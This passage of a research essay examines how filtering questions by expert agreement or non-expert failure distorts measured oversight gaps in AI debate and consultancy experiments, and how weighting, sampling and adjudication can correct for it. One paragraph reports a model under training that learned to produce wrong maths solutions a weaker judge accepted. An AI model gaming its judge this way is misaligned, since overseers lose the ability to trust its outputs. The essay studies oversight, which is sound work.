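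Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. Let t be the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI argues for it, and f the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an AI argues for that one. The agent score difference is log t − log f. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.6, it is about 0.29. Researchers can calculate it only if they know which answer is true, so it suits a filtered set. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that protocols that do well in such experiments may do well only in domains where the truth is available.

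A comparison on the retained questions is valid for those questions. It carries over to the target distribution only if the difference between the protocols is similar on the questions that the filter dropped. Let r be the share of questions retained, d₁ the difference between protocols on those questions, and d₀ the difference on the dropped ones. The difference on all questions is then:

r × d₁ + (1 − r) × d₀

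GPQA Diamond retains 198 of 448 questions, so r is 0.44. Suppose that debate beats consultancy by 10 points on Diamond. If the two do equally well on the other 250 questions, debate's overall lead is only 4.4 points. Consultancy would lead overall only if it beat debate by more than 7.9 points on those 250. Filtering can therefore change the size of the lead more easily than it can change which method ranks first.

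But rankings can reverse when two protocols fail on different kinds of question. Kenton and colleagues also ran versions of debate and consultancy in which the stronger model chose which answer to defend. Judges did slightly better with a lone consultant than with debate when the model chose the right answer, and much worse when it chose the wrong one. Which protocol wins therefore depends on how often the stronger model is right. Suppose, for illustration, that consultancy judges are right 95% of the time when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong, and that debate judges are right 85% and 50% of the time. Consultancy then wins only if the model is right on more than three quarters of the questions. A filter that drops questions on which experts disagree probably also drops many that the model would get wrong, which would favour consultancy.

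Elasky and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the rate at which they rejected right ones.

### Results on other kinds of question

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran their main experiments on nine tasks of 128 questions each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. In three reading tasks, the judge could not see the text. In five "closed" tasks, on subjects such as maths, logic and science, the judge could see everything the debaters could. One task used images. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone, without access to any hidden text.

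| Judge | Reading, text hidden | Closed | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

One of the reading tasks drew on the 400 QuALITY questions that Khan and colleagues had filtered for their model judges. The other two were BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA in which the debaters could see an expert's explanation. So debate's advantage over direct answering extended beyond the filtered QuALITY questions, but it depended on hiding the text from the judges. Judges who could read the text did best.

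Khan and colleagues had already seen something similar when they used GPT-4 as both debater and judge and hid no information from the judge. Debate beat simpler methods on only one of ten benchmarks, which was one of their reasons for recommending QuALITY. It is reasonable to develop a protocol on a benchmark where it has an effect, but choosing a test set for that reason makes the protocol look more widely useful than it is.

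Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still summarised the evidence as showing that, without hidden information, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. Results from 2026 have partly changed that assessment.

Elasky and colleagues hid no information from their judges. They tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and debate beat consultancy on three of them by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. It made no difference on the other two pairings. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

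Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking early at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap. An experiment in which judges only score finished debates would not detect this benefit.

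In Carro and colleagues' experiments, which also hid no information, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Debate beat consultancy, as it did on QuALITY, but accuracy with debate was about 30 points below the 88% that Khan and colleagues measured. The judges, topics and debaters all differed, so the gap can't all be attributed to the filter. With AI judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

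The largest shift in a ranking appears in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which has 620 disputed questions. The paper compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the two expert models argue for their answers separately and the judge reads both arguments. The table averages the results for two weak judges and two pairs of experts.

| Benchmark | Debate | Double consultancy |
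|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 52.1% | 59.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38.2% | 55.3% |

With the same models and the same selection rule, debate is 1 point ahead on one benchmark and 17 points behind on another. These results show that the difference between two protocols can vary greatly from one set of questions to another, although they compare benchmarks rather than retained and dropped questions.

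The defence of filtering supports some results better than others. Khan and colleagues' human judges saw debates and consultancies about the same 47 questions, so debate's 10-point lead over consultancy is a fair comparison for those questions. The 28-point uplift over unaided judges is less secure, because the unaided judges answered a separate batch of 24 questions. The share of the gap between unaided judges and experts that debate closed is less secure still, because the expert accuracy of 89% is for all of HARD. Debate closed 97% of the gap if experts would also score 89% on these questions, but 70% if they would score 100%. The experiment did not measure the judges' accuracy or debate's lead on the questions that the filter removed.

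## The case that filtering distorts the oversight gap

Nobody measured the judges on the questions that the filter removed, but the error from removing them follows an exact formula. The formula applies to any rule for choosing questions, so it can show when a filtered score will be too high, too low or right.

### The covariance identity

Take all the questions in the target distribution. For each one, let G be 1 if the test-taker answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if the filter keeps the question and 0 if it drops it. Accuracy on all questions is then mean(G), and the share of questions kept, f, is mean(R). The product RG is 1 only when the filter keeps a question and the test-taker gets it right, so accuracy on the retained set is mean(RG) ÷ mean(R). Subtracting accuracy on all questions gives:

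mean(RG) ÷ mean(R) − mean(G) = [mean(RG) − mean(R) × mean(G)] ÷ mean(R)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. It is positive if the filter tends to keep questions that the test-taker gets right, and negative if it tends to keep those the test-taker gets wrong. Therefore:

accuracy on the retained set − accuracy on all questions = Cov(R, G) ÷ f

Suppose an overseer gets 6 of 10 questions right, and a filter keeps 5 questions, including 4 of those 6. The overseer scores 80% on the kept questions and 60% overall, so filtering raises the score by 20 points. This error equals the covariance between a question being kept and being answered correctly, 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, divided by the share of questions kept, 0.5. It also equals the share of questions dropped times the difference in accuracy between kept and dropped questions, 0.5 × (80 − 40) = 20 points.

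Survey statisticians have long used this identity. Meng (2018) derives it in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, where R records who responded to a survey, and calls it a trivial variation of one that Hartley and Ross published in 1954. Meng also writes the error as the product of the correlation between R and G, the square root of (1 − f) ÷ f, and the standard deviation of G. For a given correlation and standard deviation, a filter that keeps 44% of questions, as GPQA Diamond does, causes about twice the error of one that keeps 75%.

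The product depends on the share of questions kept, not on how many there are, so writing more questions and passing them through the same filter makes a score more precise without making it less biased. Meng uses a survey of voters in the 2016 US election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a vote and supporting Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

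The identity assumes that G records the truth. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of a large COVID-19 survey, stresses that the identity does not directly apply to data with measurement error, and that a small total error can hide serious problems. A wrong answer key in an oversight test is a measurement error, so it needs separate treatment.

### Which way each figure moves

The identity applies to an overseer's or expert's accuracy when G is that person's correctness. It applies to the oversight gap when G is the expert's correctness minus the overseer's, and to the uplift when G is the overseer's correctness with assistance minus their correctness without it. The error in the gap is the error in the expert's accuracy minus the error in the overseer's, so it can be zero even when both accuracies are wrong.

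If a filter keeps a two-answer question when two experts agree, and each expert is independently right with probability x, it keeps the question with probability x² + (1 − x)². This is 90.5% when x is 95%, 52% when x is 60%, and 50%, its minimum, when the experts are guessing. It rises again when experts do worse than chance, reaching 90.5% when x is 5%. The filter therefore favours questions that nearly all experts get right and questions that nearly all get wrong. Expert accuracy on the retained set will be too high if the first kind is much more common, which seems likely in most subjects, and could be too low in a test full of popular misconceptions.

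Filtering also raises the overseer's score if the questions experts agree on are easier for the overseer, but not if the overseer is guessing. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who had not read the story were close to 50% on nearly every question, so filtering by expert agreement could hardly change their unaided accuracy. When the overseer's accuracy stays the same, any increase in expert accuracy widens the measured gap by the same amount.

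In general, the error in the gap depends on where the gap is widest:

- If experts lead overseers by more on the questions that experts agree about, filtering makes the gap look too wide.
- If their lead is the same on every question, the gap is correct.
- If their lead is greater on disputed questions, filtering makes the gap look too narrow.

The last case might arise in a field where overseers can handle the routine questions but need experts for the difficult ones. Suppose experts score 95% on 600 routine questions and 75% on 400 difficult ones, while overseers score 90% and 50%. The true gap is 13 points. Two experts would agree on about 543 of the routine questions and 250 of the difficult ones, and the gap on those 793 questions is 11.3 points.

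Filtering makes the uplift look too large if assistance helps most on questions that experts agree about. This is plausible for debate, since a debater can more easily show that an answer is right if the text clearly supports it. If assistance mainly helps on difficult questions, filtering instead makes the uplift look too small.

Because the gap is an average over the included questions, it also depends on the mix of tests that researchers combine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) pooled questions from nine existing sets, including QuALITY's HARD questions and GPQA Diamond. Without one set that was too easy for the AI, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the majority vote of human participants scored 49.9%, a gap of 19 points. The gap was 32 points on one set and 7 on another, and the humans scored slightly higher than the AI on a set about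 detecting deception. Giving equal weight to each of the eight remaining sets, instead of to each question, would reduce the overall gap to about 15 points.

Researchers may check a filter by comparing the topics of the questions before and after filtering. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for questions about responsibility and blame, after dropping 1,161 of 8,800 on which two experts gave different labels. The broad composition hardly changed, but the mix of judgements did. According to the paper, such comparisons do not recover the excluded disagreements. A filter that removes the questions people find hardest within each topic can distort measured accuracy while leaving the topics unchanged.

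### A test with a thousand questions

Suppose the target distribution has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. Of these, 600 are clear and 400 are contested, but every question has a correct answer. Experts get 95% of the clear questions and 60% of the contested ones right, while overseers get 80% and 55% right. Within each type, all raters' errors are independent. Because these figures are invented, we know the true accuracies and can compare them with what researchers would measure.

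On all 1,000 questions, experts score 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81% and overseers score 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 55 = 70%, so the true gap is 11 points.

Now two experts serve as validators, and the researchers keep every question on which they agree, using the shared answer as the key.

| Type | Questions | Validators agree and are right | Validators agree and are wrong | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 541.5 | 1.5 | 543 |
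| Contested | 400 | 144 | 64 | 208 |
| All | 1,000 | 685.5 | 65.5 | 751 |

The answer key is wrong on 65.5 of the 751 retained questions (8.7%), and nearly all of these are contested. The filter reduces the share of contested questions from 40% to 28%, but some remain because two people who are often wrong will often be wrong on the same question.

The same retained set can produce several different gaps, depending on whose answers the researchers use and what they score them against:

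| Questions | Scored against | Expert accuracy | Overseer accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Truth | 81.0% | 70.0% | 11.0 |
| Retained 751, fresh raters | Truth | 85.3% | 73.1% | 12.2 |
| Retained 751, fresh raters | Key | 83.4% | 72.1% | 11.3 |
| Retained 751, validators as the experts | Key | 100% | 72.1% | 27.9 |

The second row shows the error described by the identity. Dividing the covariances, 0.0323 for the expert and 0.0231 for the overseer, by 0.751 gives increases of 4.3 and 3.1 points. The gap widens by 1.2 points because the expert leads by 15 points on clear questions and 5 on contested ones, and the filter raised the proportion of clear questions.

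The third row adds the effect of wrong keys. On a two-answer question with a wrong key, a rater matches the key only by being wrong. If the key is wrong on a share e of the retained questions, and a rater is right on a share w of the questions with wrong keys, the wrong keys change the rater's score by e × (1 − 2w). Fresh experts are right on 61% of these questions and lose 1.9 points, while overseers are right on 56% and lose 1.0. Wrong keys therefore lower the better rater's score more, which here cancels most of the widening. The measured gap of 11.3 points is close to the true 11 only because these two errors offset each other.

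The last row has by far the largest error. The validators score 100% on the retained questions because their agreed answers serve as the key. That is 19 points above the true expert accuracy of 81%. Wrong keys account for 8.7 points of the difference, since the validators were right on only 91.3% of the questions they agreed on. Another 6.0 points are the gap between the validators and fresh experts, who score 85.3% against the true answers. The remaining 4.3 points come from the higher proportion of clear questions among the retained questions.

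Fresh raters remove the first two parts only if their errors are independent of the validators' errors, but real experts share textbooks, training and mistakes. If all experts gave the same answer to every question, the filter would keep all 1,000 questions, the answer key would be wrong on 190 of them, and fresh experts would match the key every time. Overseers whose errors are unrelated to the experts' would match it on 66.6% of questions, so the measured gap would be 33.4 points. Recruiting more experts of the same kind would not reveal the errors in the key.

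### Fresh raters and regression to the mean

Fresh experts score lower than the validators because of regression to the mean. When researchers select cases for their extreme measurements and then measure them again, the second measurements are on average less extreme. *Regression toward the mean* notes that people may mistake this change for a real effect when it comes from how the cases were selected.

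In the 1,000-question example, whether two validators agree depends partly on whether the question is clear or contested, and partly on which answers they happen to give. Selecting for agreement therefore favours both clear questions and chance matches, but only the larger share of clear questions raises agreement among new raters. Fresh experts correctly answer about 60% of the 208 contested questions that passed, the same rate as on the 192 that failed. Two fresh experts would agree on about 80% of the retained questions, compared with 75% of all questions and the validators' 100% agreement on the retained set.

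*Regressive research* describes the same mistake in psychology, where researchers look for unconscious mental processes by testing whether participants were aware of something and then studying those who seem unaware. If the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group would include many aware people. These people would perform well on the main task, and researchers would wrongly attribute their performance to unconscious processes.

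Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured how much this matters for a real test set. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. A team led by Recht had built a new version of its test set to see whether image classifiers would do as well on new pictures. The team asked about ten people to confirm each picture's label, then chose new pictures that were confirmed about as often as the old ones. Classifiers still did 11.7 points worse on the new set.

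Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new people per picture. People had confirmed the new pictures slightly more often than the old ones in the original votes (73% against 71%), but confirmed them less often in the new votes (80.7% against 85.2%). Confirmation rates rose for both sets, probably because the team screened its workers more strictly, so the comparison between the sets matters more than the levels. The new pictures came from a pool with a lower true rate of confirmation, and those that matched the old ones included many whose ten original voters happened to confirm them more often than people generally would. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the drop in accuracy unexplained.

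To rule out differences between the two groups of voters, Engstrom and colleagues also split the original votes, using five per picture to repeat the selection and setting the rest aside. The confirmation rate was 2 to 3 points higher in those five votes than in the rest. The reused votes alone could not have revealed this gap, because they agree with the selection by design. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Those tosses make the coins look as if they always land heads, and only new tosses can show that they don't.

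Builders of oversight tests could do the same with the validators they already pay. If five experts answer every question, two could decide which questions stay, and the other three's answers could be used to measure expert accuracy. The answer key would still come from the validators, so its errors would remain, but the filter would no longer guarantee a perfect expert score.

### How a second filter collects wrong keys

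Many oversight tests also drop questions that non-experts get right. In the example, suppose one non-expert who is as accurate as the overseers answers the 751 agreed questions, and the researchers keep only those where this person's answer differs from the key.

| Type | Key | Before | Chance that the non-expert misses it | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Right | 541.5 | 20% | 108.3 |
| Clear | Wrong | 1.5 | 80% | 1.2 |
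| Contested | Right | 144 | 45% | 64.8 |
| Contested | Wrong | 64 | 55% | 35.2 |
| All | | 751 | | 209.5 |

On average 209.5 questions remain, and the key is wrong on 36.4 of them, or 17.4%. The second filter doubles the rate of wrong keys because a non-expert who correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked as missing it. The filter also raises the share of contested questions to 48%, higher than in the original 1,000.

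Fresh experts now match the key on 74.4% of the questions and fresh overseers on 66.0%, a gap of 8.4 points. The gap would be 10.2 points if their answers were scored against the truth. Choosing questions that a non-expert failed has therefore narrowed the gap between fresh experts and fresh overseers. If the researchers reuse the validators' answers, however, the gap is 100 points whatever the true figures are, because the two experts score 100% and the non-expert scores 0%. With fresh raters, the filter can widen the gap only if non-experts reliably fail certain questions that experts can answer.

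If the researchers ask three non-experts and keep only the questions that a majority get wrong, about 156 questions remain. The answer key is wrong on 24% of those, and when fresh raters are scored against it, the gap between experts and overseers falls to 6.1 points. This filter therefore makes the test harder but worse at distinguishing experts from overseers.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this enrichment of wrong labels on real data. Researchers have twice relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by hand, so Guo could filter the images by which classifiers got them wrong and count the wrong labels among those that remained. Under one relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among images that one common classifier got wrong, about a quarter of the set, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group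 got wrong. Under the other relabelling, the last figure was 69%.

Guo's formula has the same structure as the calculation above. If π is the share of wrong labels at the start, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the filter, and f the share of all images that survive, the share of wrong labels among survivors is πc ÷ f. Under the strictest filter, about 21% of wrongly labelled images survive, compared with fewer than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Each time a filter halved the number of images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. The invented figures for the 1,000 questions give almost the same factor, 1.45.

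Wrong labels can make up a larger share of the items a filter keeps when the filter is more accurate. On CIFAR-10, another set of labelled images, 0.8% of labels were wrong, and Guo's classifiers seldom misread a correctly labelled picture. The strictest filters kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels. By the same reasoning, a question that GPQA's skilled non-experts get wrong is more likely to have a wrong answer key than one that a hurried reader gets wrong.

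However, selecting questions that models get wrong doesn't always raise the share of wrong labels, because a careful human check can remove the errors that the filter lets in. The released version of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a classifier got wrong, had wrong labels on about 10% of the images that one annotator could decide, no more than ImageNet itself. After the filter was applied, people picked out the clear pictures of a single object. Guo found a similar result for AdVQA, a set of picture questions that had fooled models. Its builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid, and 10.5% of its answers were in dispute, compared with 19.2% in the ordinary set it resembles.

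Text questions provide similar evidence. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) introduces an oversight benchmark of 1,858 pairs of research proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is a copy into which a model has inserted a methodological flaw. The test-taker must choose the sounder one. People with graduate training in machine learning then judged whether the flaws in a sample of the pairs were real and consequential.

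| Top three models that chose correctly | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 66% |
| One | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 47 | 94% |
| Three | 41 | 93% |

Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid. If they had kept only the pairs that all three models failed on, the share of doubtful pairs would have risen from about 14% to 34%. Only one person reviewed each pair, and 82 of the 210 reviewed pairs were not from the final benchmark. The reviewers saw the intended flaw before giving their verdict, which may have made them more inclined to accept it.

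*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a larger effect. Experts re-examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which Guo counts among the benchmarks built from questions that current models failed. After the experts removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%, and Fable 5's from 47% to 76%. Most of the errors they found were in the benchmark, not in the models' answers. Selecting questions that models failed can't explain the whole effect, since scores also rose substantially on three benchmarks drawn from public sources after the same corrections, and faulty automatic graders caused most of the problems in two of them.

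GPQA Diamond, which has both kinds of filter, seems much more reliable. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), 20 new expert validators, most of them with doctorates in relevant fields, reviewed solutions to its 198 questions. The team marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the new validators disagreed with the writers. This rate is far below the 17% or 24% in the invented example, probably because GPQA's experts do much better than 60% on its difficult questions. However, the new validators reviewed solutions that a model had drafted from the question writer's explanation, and they might have found more errors without it. One of the original validators had already expressed doubt about several of the seven.

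The two filters also work against each other, because an expert-agreement filter removes contested questions and a non-expert-failure filter then raises their proportion among those left. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tests a method that drops the examples a model finds easy, using two sets of sentence pairs labelled by several people. The stronger the model doing the filtering, the less the human labellers agreed about the remaining examples.

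### The share of the gap closed

Because filtering changes both the gap and the uplift, it also changes the ratio between them. Researchers use this ratio under other names. In weak-to-strong generalization, where a weak model's labels train a stronger one, Burns and colleagues defined the "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it as:

(weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

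The ceiling is the score of the strong model after training on correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* uses the measure to score methods that its model Claude devises, with the weak model standing in for human overseers. Researchers can train and test the ceiling model on the same questions as the other models, whereas in sandwiching the ceiling comes from people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes the expert as an approximate upper bound and measures an oversight method by how far non-expert supervision falls short of expert supervision.

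Suppose that an AI assistant raises overseers' accuracy on the clear questions among the 1,000 from 80% to 90% but doesn't change it on the contested ones. Their accuracy on all the questions then rises from 70% to 76%, which closes 6 points of the 11-point gap.

| Questions and scoring | Unaided | Assisted | Expert ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, truth | 70.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% | 55% |
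| Retained 751, fresh experts, truth | 73.1% | 80.3% | 85.3% | 59% |
| Retained 751, fresh experts, key | 72.1% | 79.3% | 83.4% | 64% |
| Retained 751, validators as the experts, key | 72.1% | 79.3% | 100% | 26% |

The assistant is the same in every row. The filter makes the assistant look a little better than it is with fresh experts. When the validators' perfect score is the ceiling, the assistant seems to close only about a quarter of the gap, because most of the apparent gap comes from wrong keys and lucky agreement, which no assistant could overcome.

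If the assistant instead raised overseers to the experts' 60% on contested questions and had no effect on clear ones, the second row would understate its benefit. The assistant would close 18% of the gap on all questions but 11% on the retained ones. A developer who used filtered tests to choose between these two assistants would pick the right one here, but would overestimate the difference between them.

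Khan and colleagues could avoid part of this problem with their AI judges. They gave a model the whole story, and it scored 92.5%. Human readers had chosen the questions, so the model was a fresh rater, and its score is a ceiling for the same kind of judge on the same retained set. The judge scored 48% unaided and 75.6% when judging a debate, so debate closed about 62% of the gap. For human judges, they had only the 89% borrowed from HARD. The example supports their view that this figure is too low, since fresh experts do better on agreed questions than on all of them. It also suggests that the right figure is below 100%.

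The ratio's baseline can also mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who has not read the story sees less information alone than in a debate, so any procedure that shows the judge passages of the text would produce some of the uplift. If an expert-agreement filter favours questions that a short passage can settle, it will increase this part of the uplift.

Selecting questions on which the ceiling model is weak narrows the oversight gap, whereas selecting questions on which the overseer is weak widens it. Xu and colleagues tested assistance mainly on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. On those questions, the model scored 37.7% and unaided people 28.4%, a gap of about 9 points, compared with 19 on the full set. People who saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, scored 38.3%. By the usual formula, this assistance closed 106%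 of the gap. Most of the gain came from questions on which the model's suggestions were correct, and people improved little when the model was wrong. The share of the gap closed is high in large part because the AI had only a small lead on the selected questions.

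## The case that full accuracy can be recovered

Filtering distorts the oversight gap because the score leaves out the dropped questions. Medical researchers can often correct for unverified patients without verifying them all, and researchers who test AI oversight can do the same for dropped questions if they have the right records.

### From patients to questions

Each part of a medical accuracy study has a counterpart in a test of whether an overseer can spot an AI's mistakes.

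| Medical study | Oversight test |
|---|---|
| Patient | Question the AI has answered |
| Positive index test | Overseer judges the AI's answer wrong |
| Disease | The AI's answer is wrong |
| Verification | The question has a trusted key |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong answers the overseer flags |
| Specificity | Share of right answers the overseer accepts |
| Recorded information, such as age | Subject, raters' confidence, validators' votes |

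*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that fits this table. The questions were 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models, and the overseers were crowdworkers who judged whether each sentence was accurate. A model with a search engine also rated every sentence, and the researchers recorded its confidence. Careful human raters had supplied a key for all the sentences, so we can work out what a partial key would have shown.

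The crowdworkers' majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences, and the model on 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the crowdworkers scored 71.3% and the model 60.5%. If the team had had the correct answers for only those 280, the crowdworkers would have looked 11 points better than the model, although they were 7 points worse overall.

A random sample of the other 1,638 sentences would have corrected this impression. The published figures imply that the crowdworkers scored about 82.2% on them and the model about 92.4%. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the crowdworkers 0.146 × 71.3 + 0.854 × 82.2 = 80.6%, which is their score on the full set. With keys for 100 of the 1,638, the estimate would have had a margin of error of about 6 points for the crowdworkers and 4 for the model. (The margin of error here is the distance from an estimate to either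 end of its 95% confidence interval.)

### A design that fits exactly

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and an overseer flags 200 of the answers as wrong. Experts check all 200, since flagged answers need follow-up anyway. They also check a random 100 of the 800 answers that the overseer accepted. They find 120 wrong answers among the flagged ones and 10 in the sample of accepted ones.

The Begg–Greenes correction applies here unchanged because the overseer's verdict is known for every answer, every answer has some chance of being checked, and the experts check a random sample of the accepted answers. If 10% of the sampled answers are wrong, about 80 of the 800 accepted answers are wrong. The overseer caught 120 of about 200 wrong answers, a sensitivity of about 60%. Counting only the checked answers would give 120 of 130, or 92%.

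The overseer was right about 120 + 720 = 840 of the 1,000 answers, or 84%, compared with 70% of the 300 that experts checked. The correction is less precise for sensitivity than for accuracy. Ten wrong answers in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, which puts sensitivity between 49% and 78%, while the margin of error on accuracy is under 5 points.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues call this pattern "data missing by study design" and consider it efficient when the disease is rare, as in screening. The same reasoning applies to an AI that is usually right, because experts don't have to read hundreds of correct answers. But as in medicine, the sample has to contain enough mistakes to give a usable estimate of sensitivity.

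### What a filtered test must have kept

In most oversight tests, researchers choose the questions before any overseer sees them, so the filter depends on the validators' answers and not on the overseer's verdicts. To correct for it, researchers need three records:

- **Every question written**, including the dropped ones. Without these, they cannot tell how large a share of the target distribution is missing.
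- **Every validator's answer**, and not only the final decision to keep or drop the question. The answers show why a question was dropped and which retained questions resemble it.
- **The overseer's verdicts on the dropped questions.** These play the part of the index test results for unverified patients.

If researchers kept the dropped questions, they can show them to new overseers at any time and collect the missing verdicts, whereas a hospital may not be able to scan a patient again years later. Collecting the verdicts requires no expert, because an overseer's verdict does not depend on the answer key. If the test measures debate, the team also has to run debates on those questions.

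Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise medical researchers to report the characteristics of verified and unverified patients separately, and to show in a flowchart where results went missing. A test builder could publish the same information about kept and dropped questions with almost no extra work.

A non-expert-failure filter is easy to undo because the questions it drops often already have answer keys. In QuALITY, 3,377 of the retained questions lack the HARD label, and their answers passed the same checks as those of the 3,360 that have it. An experimenter who used only HARD questions could run the same overseers on a random sample of the others and average the two accuracies, weighted by group size. An expert-agreement filter is harder to undo because the experts' votes gave no trusted key for the questions it drops. Recovering full accuracy then requires either an assumption about those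 questions or more work by experts.

### Reweighting within recorded groups

Suppose the assumption is that kept and dropped questions of the same recorded type are alike. Researchers then calculate the overseer's accuracy separately for each group of retained questions and average the results, weighting each group by its share of all the questions written:

accuracy = Σ (share of all questions in the group) × (accuracy on the group's retained questions)

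In the invented test of 1,000 questions, 600 clear and 400 contested, overseers score 70%. Two validators agree on 751 of the questions, and overseers are right on 73.1% of those. They are right on 80% of the retained clear questions and 55% of the retained contested ones. If the writers had labelled each question as clear or contested, weighting these two figures by each type's share of the full test would give a corrected figure of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 55 = 70%.

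Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer. The filter kept 543 of the 600 clear questions, so each kept question gets a weight of 600/543, or 1.10. It kept 208 of the 400 contested questions, so each of those gets a weight of 400/208, or 1.92.

The simplest form of the Begg–Greenes correction groups cases only by the result of the index test, which in this example is the overseer's choice between answers A and B. If that choice is unrelated to how hard the question is, reweighting by it leaves the score at 73.1%. To correct the score, the groups have to capture whatever made the validators disagree. Candidates for grouping include the question's subject, the validators' stated confidence and the time they spent.

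With many such factors, some combinations will contain few retained questions or none. Arifin and Yusof describe a solution by He and McDermott, who combine all the factors into a single estimate of each case's chance of verification and then group cases with similar estimates. For a filtered test, this means grouping questions by how likely they were to pass the filter.

The pattern of the validators' votes should be the best guide for reweighting the retained questions, since the filter acts on it directly. But a strict filter removes every question with certain vote patterns. If five validators answer each question and the rule requires unanimity, no questions with a 4–1 or 3–2 vote remain to reweight. Someone then has to find the correct answers to a few of those questions.

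Reweighting also carries over errors in the answer key. When the key is the validators' shared answers instead of the truth, the overseers match it on 79.8% of the retained clear questions and 51.9% of the contested ones. The corrected figure is then 68.7%, which is 1.3 points too low. Most of the key's errors are on contested questions, and the correction gives those questions more weight.

### Adjudicating a random sample of disputes

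Adjudication is a further, more careful expert decision on a question, for example by experts who have more time than the validators or can see both validators' reasoning. If adjudicators settle a random sample of the disputed questions, researchers no longer need to assume that disputed questions resemble agreed ones.

In the example, the two validators disagree on 249 questions, of which 57 are clear and 192 contested. Researchers choose 50 of the 249 at random. For now, assume that each has a right answer and that the adjudicators find it. On average, the overseers will be right on 60.7% of the 50, because they get 80% of the clear questions and 55% of the contested ones. They match the key on 72.1% of the 751 agreed questions. The combined estimate is:

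0.751 × 72.1 + 0.249 × 60.7 = 69.3%

This is much closer to the true 70% than the 72.1% on the retained set alone. The adjudicated questions also narrow the range of accuracies consistent with the data. For cases where nobody checks the remaining answers, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculate bounds by counting those answers as all wrong, then as all right. Here the overseers' accuracy would be between 54% and 79%.

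The 50 disputes must be chosen at random. If adjudicators could pick them, they would probably pick those whose answers they could find, and these may also be easier for overseers.

How many questions to adjudicate depends on the share of questions in dispute. Let d be that share, p the overseer's accuracy on disputed questions, and m the number adjudicated. The margin of error that this part adds to the combined estimate is:

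1.96 × d × √(p(1 − p) ÷ m)

With d = 0.249, p = 0.607 and m = 50, the margin of error is 3.4 points either way. The sample's own margin is about 13.5 points, but only a quarter of the questions are disputed, so the margin on the final figure is about a quarter as large. The formula slightly overstates the error when the sample is a large part of the disputed set. Correcting for this gives a margin of about 3.0 points for accuracy on these 1,000 questions. If the 1,000 are a random sample from a wider target distribution, that sampling adds uncertainty and raises the margin to about 4.1 points.

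Rearranging the formula gives the sample size for a chosen margin:

m = p(1 − p) × (1.96 × d ÷ margin)²

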